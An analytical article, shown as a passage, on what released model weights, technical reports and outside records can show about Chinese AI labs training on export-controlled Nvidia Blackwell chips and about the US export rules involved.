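| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000–1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500–600 | 2,000 |

The top of each range is 8 to 18 times the bottom, so the ranges show the uncertainty better than the best estimates do. The counts would be two-thirds higher if the labs reached only 21 per cent, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, and more than a third lower at the 55 per cent ByteDance reported.

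DePue tested the arithmetic on V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 GPUs, against the 2,048 DeepSeek reported. This match is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because DeepSeek's own figures imply a utilisation of 35 per cent for V3. Assuming that utilisation, the calculation reproduces DeepSeek's GPU-hours, and the number of GPUs then depends only on how long the run lasted. Nobody outside the labs knows the utilisation or the run length for the Blackwell models.

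The estimates also changed between versions of DePue's report. The table uses figures from the text dated 12 November. The next day, *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* gave 4,500 GPUs for Kimi K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and about 12,000 for all five runs, whereas the table's best estimates total between 6,600 and 9,250. The Vanguard noted that Unemployment Labs had revised the report on 12 November, but it is unclear from the press coverage which set of figures is later. The higher estimates are still within the table's ranges, and DePue and his colleagues wrote that they were not confident in their counts.

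The cost estimates changed with the GPU counts. DePue assumed about $70,000 per GPU, based on a Wall Street Journal report of 36,000 Blackwells for ByteDance in Malaysia at more than $2.5 billion. At that price, the largest clusters would cost $150 million to $200 million each in the 12 November text, and $200 million to $300 million in the version that Financial Express quoted. These are prices for buying the hardware, so they can't be compared with the $5.6 million rental figure for V3, and a lab that rented its Blackwells would not have paid them.

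A Blackwell GB200 also performs about two and a half times as many operations per second as a Hopper H800 at the same utilisation, so 2,000 to 2,500 GB200s would correspond to roughly 5,000 to 6,400 H800s. By this estimate, V4-Pro's run had two and a half to three times the computing speed of V3's.

### Reception and independent checks

Much of the early coverage went further than DePue's summary. Fernholz wrote in TechCrunch that the labs had trained the models on restricted Nvidia chips, though not necessarily entirely on those chips. Tom's Hardware also called the study strong evidence of training. Owen pointed out that the report establishes only where the starting values came from. DePue is partly responsible for the confusion, because he wrote in his list of findings that the six models "read as Blackwell-trained", a stronger claim than the one in his summary.

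Independent verification was limited in the first days. According to Soha, DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked the results, but he did not name them. Both companies compete with the four Chinese labs, and readers can't judge how thorough an anonymous check was. Soha also cites a 14 November analysis in which the publication New Runtime found that DePue's public code repository had data for five sets of weights, but not for V4-Pro or K3.1-Pro, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs.

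Kasanmascheff reports that DePue was offering the scripts, the selected rows and the test results to reviewers on request. These may be the materials for the physical tests, which would explain why Soha describes the code as public. In either case, V4-Flash is the model to check first, because DeepSeek's weights are public and PyTorch is free. A sceptic with the seed and a rented B300 can see whether the 445 rows come out the same. If they did not, the study would lose its best result, and DePue must have known that others would try. This makes a fabricated result unlikely, but it is no substitute for a published replication.

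The Vanguard found no comment from the four labs in the coverage it reviewed in mid-November. If DeepSeek denied ever using Blackwell, it would have to explain where 445 rows of identical numbers came from. Saying that it generated the starting values on a Blackwell system but trained on other chips would be consistent with the evidence, and the lab could support that claim with training logs.

### What the weights add to the V3 report

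DeepSeek's V3 report gives the type and number of chips and the length of the training run, but outsiders have to trust the lab for all of it. The physical evidence in V3's weights can narrow down the chip only by its number of SMs.

| | V3 report | V3 weights | V4 report | V4 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip generation | Hopper | Hopper | Not stated | Blackwell |
| Exact chip | H800 | H800, H100 or H200 | Not stated | B200 or B300 for Flash; GB200 or GB300 for Pro |
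| Number of chips | 2,048 | No evidence | Not stated | No evidence |
| Length of the run | 2.788 million GPU-hours | No evidence | Not stated | No evidence |

The weights confirm part of DeepSeek's account of V3. If the lab had secretly started the model on Blackwells or on its old A100s, which have 108 SMs, an H100 would not have reproduced the surviving values. The H100 layout also counts against Ascend chips, which have no SMs. But the weights can't show whether DeepSeek used H100s, as its critics alleged, because H100s and H800s leave the same pattern. Unemployment Labs relied on the labs' own disclosures when it listed V3, Kimi K2 and K2.5 as "H800".

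To tell the H800 from the H100, a reader has to rely on the communication workarounds described in V3's report, and the weights don't affect that evidence.

DeepSeek's V4 report doesn't name the chip, but the weights are strong evidence of its generation. DeepSeek didn't publish its GPU-hours, so the number of chips is uncertain by a factor of eight for V4-Pro and eighteen for V4-Flash. If it had, outsiders could have compared the figure with Blackwell's rated speed, as they could compare V3's figure with the H800's.

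## Whether the clues can show export-control evasion

The weights of DeepSeek-V4 are strong evidence that the lab had the use of Blackwell chips, but that alone doesn't show that anyone evaded export controls. The US rules restrict who may send which chips to whom. To show that somebody broke them, an investigator has to establish five things:

1. Which chip it was.
2. When the supplier exported or resold it.
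3. Who bought it, and where that company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters.
4. Where the chip was.
5. Whether the supplier needed a licence and had one.

A case for evasion needs all five. An investigator who is 90 per cent sure of each, on independent evidence, should be only 59 per cent sure of all five together.

Engineering evidence can show more about possible export-control evasion for Blackwell chips than for Hopper chips. Nvidia began shipping Blackwells only after the November 2023 rules took effect, so a Blackwell pattern in the weights identifies the chip and shows that it shipped after the rules. A Hopper pattern doesn't show which Hopper chip the lab used or when the lab bought it, because the pattern could come from an H800 that a Chinese lab bought before those rules. Neither pattern shows who paid for the chips, which country they were in or what licence the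 supplier held, and labs rarely report these details.

For Blackwells, the remaining links come down to whether the chips were in China and whether a Chinese company bought them.

| | Chips in China | Chips in a third country |
|---|---|---|
| A company with its headquarters in China bought them | Supplier needed a licence | Supplier needed a licence |
| A company from elsewhere bought them and rented them to the lab | Supplier needed a licence | Disputed before 19 November 2026; licence needed for large rentals since then |

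### When DeepSeek bought its H800s

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, brought the H800 under control in 2023. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November. BIS limited the delay to 30 days because a longer one can give Chinese buyers time to stock up. But Nvidia told investors in late October that the government had applied the new licence requirement to its fastest data-centre chips, including the H800, with immediate effect. H800s that Nvidia shipped to China before then needed no licence.

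The rule restricted sales but did not require anyone to return chips or switch them off, so DeepSeek could keep using H800s it had bought earlier.

The rules also cover what BIS calls a "transfer (in-country)", a change in a chip's user or use within the same country. If another Chinese company had resold its H800s to DeepSeek in 2024, the seller would probably have needed a licence, even though the chips had entered China legally. The relevant date is therefore that of the last sale, which DeepSeek has not published.

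Hopper patterns in newer models are even harder to interpret, because BIS has considered applications to sell H200s to China case by case since January 2026. The conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026), include a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American customers, and a requirement that buyers screen remote users. A Hopper pattern in a model from late 2026 could come from licensed H200s, old H800s or smuggled H100s. Licensed H200s are the least likely of the three for now, since Fernholz reported in November that about 600,000 were still waiting in Hong Kong.

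### Buying and renting abroad

A Chinese company that wants to use Blackwell chips outside China can buy them through a foreign subsidiary or rent time on someone else's. For purchases, suppliers have needed a licence since November 2023 to export advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever that company takes delivery.

In 2025, exporters became unsure whether this requirement still applied. In January, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved it into new worldwide licence rules, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce those rules. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the original requirement still applied. The waiver of the worldwide rules did not cover chips going to companies headquartered in China, Macau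 or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added on 17 June that the requirement also covered servers and other products containing the chips.

BIS allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres that already held such chips to keep using them until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the bureau did not define the term.

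The May guidance dealt with chip exports and left open whether a Chinese company could rent the chips. BIS had previously advised that the "service of providing computational capacity" was outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) reports that cloud companies had worked on the same understanding for nearly twenty years. BIS (2025) set one limit in a policy statement, saying that a supplier or cloud company might need a licence if it knew that a model it helped a Chinese customer to train would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

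Critics in Congress considered this a loophole. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access as it controls exports, but the bill had not become law by November. In a 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP called restrictions on cloud access to advanced chips "non-existent".

#### The rule of November 2026

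BIS then acted without the new law. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has been in force since 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that it knows gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in teraflops multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 runs at 1,979 teraflops in FP8, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that it takes 758 H100s, 334 B200s or four 72-GPU racks of GB300s to exceed the limit.

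The limit makes estimates of chip counts legally relevant. Even at the bottom of DePue's ranges, the training runs for Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Ling-3.1-flash would each have exceeded it, while MiniMax-M3's would not. But the labs released all four models before the rule took effect, so the limit matters only for what they train next. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

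BIS also claimed that some rentals had needed a licence since 2023, because exporting chips "for" a Chinese company includes sending them to a data centre where that company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. National Law Review described this as a retroactive ban that may surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) called the bureau's assertions about earlier rentals "contestable". WilmerHale questioned whether BIS has the legal authority for all of the new rule, since the bureau had campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

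If BIS is right, the legality of a past rental depends on the size of the data centre. A lab that rented 2,500 GPUs would have exceeded the threshold in a data centre with 4,000 GPUs but not in one with 10,000. Arithmetic on the training run can at best show how many GPUs the lab used, not how many the data centre held.

### DeepSeek-V3: restricted chips or smuggled ones

The House committee published its investigation, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, in April 2025. The committee's 2026 report summarises the investigation's hardware finding as "training on restricted Nvidia chips". US officials made a more specific accusation in June 2025, about large volumes of H100s.

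The committee's wording doesn't distinguish chips obtained lawfully from chips obtained unlawfully. By April 2025 the H800 was restricted, so a model trained on H800s from mid-2023 would fit the description even if nobody had broken a rule. The officials' accusation would be more serious if true, because the H100 had needed a licence since 2022, but the officials published no invoices, shipping records or names of suppliers.

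Nvidia's reply that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s is not strong evidence either. Nvidia knows which customers it sold H800s to, but it has an obvious interest in denying that its chips were obtained illegally, and its reply doesn't address the accusation about H100s.

DeepSeek's technical report and weights give little support to either side of the debate, because neither clearly distinguishes the H800 from the H100. Proof that V3 was trained on H100s would come close to showing a violation, unless DeepSeek had rented them abroad. If V3 was instead trained on H800s, it would still be unclear when the last of them were sold. The public evidence therefore doesn't show a violation for V3 or rule one out for DeepSeek's wider fleet.

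### DeepSeek-V4: an account of smuggling

The accusations about V4 included an account of how DeepSeek got its chips. In December 2025, The Information cited six people familiar with the matter who said dealers had smuggled DeepSeek's Blackwells into China. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* summarises the alleged scheme. Suppliers first shipped the chips legally to data centres in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested the servers. Dealers then took the servers apart, moved the parts through customs under false pretences and rebuilt the servers in China.

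Nvidia said it had no evidence of such "phantom data centers" but that it followed up every report of smuggling.

The US official who told Reuters two months later that the Blackwells were probably in Inner Mongolia offered no evidence. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. In the same story, Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, spoke of Chinese companies' "reliance on smuggled Blackwells", although the US official had declined to explain how DeepSeek got them.

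Both accounts appeared before DeepSeek released V4 in April, so the weights were a fair test of them. The weights confirmed the chip generation. The official had predicted that DeepSeek would remove the signs, which was at most half right. The technical report doesn't name the training chip, but the weight files still contained thousands of unchanged starting values.

The weights of V4-Flash fit the reported smuggling route better than those of V4-Pro. The Information's sources say the smugglers relied on servers with eight GPUs, which are easier to transport and maintain. Nvidia sells the B200 and B300 in servers of that size, and V4-Flash's weights match the pattern of those chips. V4-Pro's weights match the pattern of the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia sells mainly in racks of 72 GPUs. Dealers may also have moved whole racks, or DeepSeek may have started training V4-Pro in a data centre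 abroad. If training started abroad, the law could treat the two models differently, even though the lab released them together.

The main gap in the evidence is still where the chips were. If they were in Inner Mongolia, somebody almost certainly broke the rules, because the official described US policy as "We're not shipping Blackwells to China."

Even then, the offender could be a dealer who lied to customs. Under the BIS rules, a company may not go ahead with a deal if it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, so DeepSeek's responsibility would depend partly on what it knew about its suppliers. There is no public evidence on what it knew.

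### Kimi K3: acquired servers and chips in Thailand

On 22 July 2026, five days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company on X of using restricted chips. He wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", as quoted in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He also accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it had trained K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable model, but evidence about chips can't settle that accusation.

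Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote the same day that he was considering sanctioning Moonshot and adding it to a trade blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*.

Kratsios made two claims about the chips, with different legal consequences. If Moonshot bought GB300 servers, the supplier needed a licence wherever it delivered them. If Moonshot only rented time on GB300s in Thailand, whether anyone needed a licence depends on the disputed reading of the 2023 rule and on Moonshot's share of the data centre. Having GB300s in Thailand was not suspicious in itself, because a data-centre company with no Chinese parent could generally import them without a licence until November 2026, when BIS added Thailand to the countries that need one, along with Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia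 and Brazil.

AsiaOne's report merged the two claims, implying that Moonshot acquired the servers and then used those same servers in Thailand. Kratsios did not specify whether they were the same machines. He also wrote "likely", and he referred to Moonshot's models in general without saying that K3 was trained in Thailand.

Kratsios published no evidence for his claim. Fernholz reported that he had cited US intelligence sources, which a government may have good reason to protect, but outsiders can't judge how reliable they are. Four months later, K3's weights partly supported the claim. Their pattern matches the GB200 and GB300, and a mismatch would have counted against it. But the pattern can't show whether the hardware was GB200 or GB300, bought or rented, or in Thailand or China.

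### The Chinese government's position

The Chinese government rejects the accusations and objects to the controls. After the February story about DeepSeek, the Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that China opposed the "expansive use of export controls" and the politicisation of trade and technology. In July, embassy spokesperson Liu Chang called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded" and said that China respects intellectual property. Lin Jian of the foreign ministry said that China had consistently opposed turning science, technology and trade into weapons.

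None of these replies included facts about chips. Liu's remark on intellectual property answered the accusation of distillation, and the reported statements did not mention the servers or Thailand. The government would probably have denied the accusations whether or not they were true, so its denials barely change how likely they are to be true.

China could help settle the matter by letting inspectors in, but that seems unlikely. US checks on chipmaking equipment in China need permission from the Chinese authorities, can take months to arrange and take place under escort, according to a letter from members of Congress quoted in the House committee's report. Checks on AI chips would probably face the same obstacles.

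### Records that could settle the open links

Shipping and payment records are the usual way to establish who bought a chip and when. The committee's report describes an August 2025 case in which US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in Los Angeles with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips through a front company, ALX Solutions. They traced at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. The money had come from companies in Hong Kong and China, not from the buyers named on the paperwork.

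A court case of this kind tests each link against documents that the defendants can dispute, but it usually targets the middlemen. To connect a shipment with a particular model, prosecutors would also need a record from where the chips ended up, such as a lab's inventory or a training log that lists the serial numbers of its GPUs. A serial number could connect several links at once, because Nvidia can look up which customer it sold the chip to and when.

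National trade statistics are much weaker evidence. Fernholz cites Epoch AI's estimates that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia accelerators in 2024 and 2025, and that about two million advanced chips entered China in those years through schemes that hid their destination. A surge in Malaysian imports is consistent with both smuggling and lawful rental to Chinese customers.

A better test is whether the chips are still running at the site listed in the paperwork. An eight-GPU B200 server can draw about 14 kilowatts, so 36,000 B200s would need about 64 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the site's electricity supply is a tenth of that, most of the chips are somewhere else or switched off.

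#### Contracts

A rental contract would show who owned the chips, who used them and for how long. In ByteDance's case, those details could determine whether export controls apply. The House committee cites reports that Aolani Cloud is deploying the 36,000 B200s for ByteDance in Malaysia, in a project worth about 25 times as much as all the hardware Aolani had before. If ByteDance is the customer for the whole project, it would use far more than half of Aolani's computing power. The BIS reading of the 2023 rule would probably cover that arrangement, but it might not if Aolani has other large customers.

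The new rule should produce more of these records. Chip sellers now have to collect information on who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If a data centre refuses to provide it, that counts as a warning sign that the seller must resolve before going ahead. Operators that want to keep large Chinese customers have to apply for licences, so BIS will learn who rents what. BIS also asked companies that had broken the older requirement to report themselves. Most of this information will go to the government, and the public may see it only if a case reaches court.

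#### Location checks

A chip's response time can also help prove its location. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that no other machine can answer in its place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the message and reply take no more than 5 milliseconds in total, the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. Inner Mongolia is roughly 3,000 kilometres from Bangkok, so a chip there would need at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Bangkok. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because networks add delays.

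The Decoder cited a Reuters report that Nvidia was developing a way to track the location of Blackwell and later chips. The House committee wants Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory for advanced chips that American companies export. Smugglers have no reason to turn on a voluntary feature, but if a chip stopped responding to location checks, Nvidia would at least know where to start investigating.

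Location checks would have to continue throughout training to show where a model was made. They also do not identify who is renting the chip. A single inspection shows even less. Nvidia vouched for the data centres of Megaspeed, a company the US and Singaporean governments have investigated, citing visits by Nvidia staff. But in The Information's account of the DeepSeek chips, the servers passed installation tests in Southeast Asia before dealers dismantled them.

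#### Licences

The last link, whether the sale was licensed, is the easiest for the US government to check because BIS knows which licences it has granted. If BIS has never licensed a Blackwell sale to DeepSeek or Moonshot, proof that either company bought a Blackwell chip would be enough to show that a supplier broke the rules. This link is one of the hardest for outsiders to check, but they could do so if licensing data were published.

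### What each kind of evidence can show

The table applies the four kinds of evidence to the five claims that the 2025 argument over DeepSeek mixed up.

| Claim | Technical report | Arithmetic | Released weights | Outside records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Can support the chip the lab names, if the engineers solved problems specific to it; weak at telling an H800 from an H100 | Can refute a chip that is too slow for the stated run; can't confirm one | Can confirm the generation of chip that produced the starting values; can't tell an H800 from an H100 or prove which chip did the training | Invoices and training logs can confirm or refute the exact chip |
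| Final run | Gives the lab's own figures | Can refute a total of GPU-hours that is too low; can't confirm the number of chips | No evidence | Training logs and cloud bills can confirm or refute the number of chips and the hours |
| Fleet | Rarely gives a figure | Can set a minimum, if the figures for the final run are true | Can show that a lab used more than one generation of chip; no evidence on numbers | Purchase records can confirm a minimum; a maximum is hard to prove |
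| Location and ownership | Rarely gives either | No evidence | No evidence | Customs papers, contracts and location checks can confirm or refute both |
| Legality | Can't confirm or refute it | Can suggest whether a rental exceeds the 2026 limit | A Blackwell pattern raises the question but can't answer it | Licence files can confirm or refute it, once other records have established the chip, date, buyer and place |
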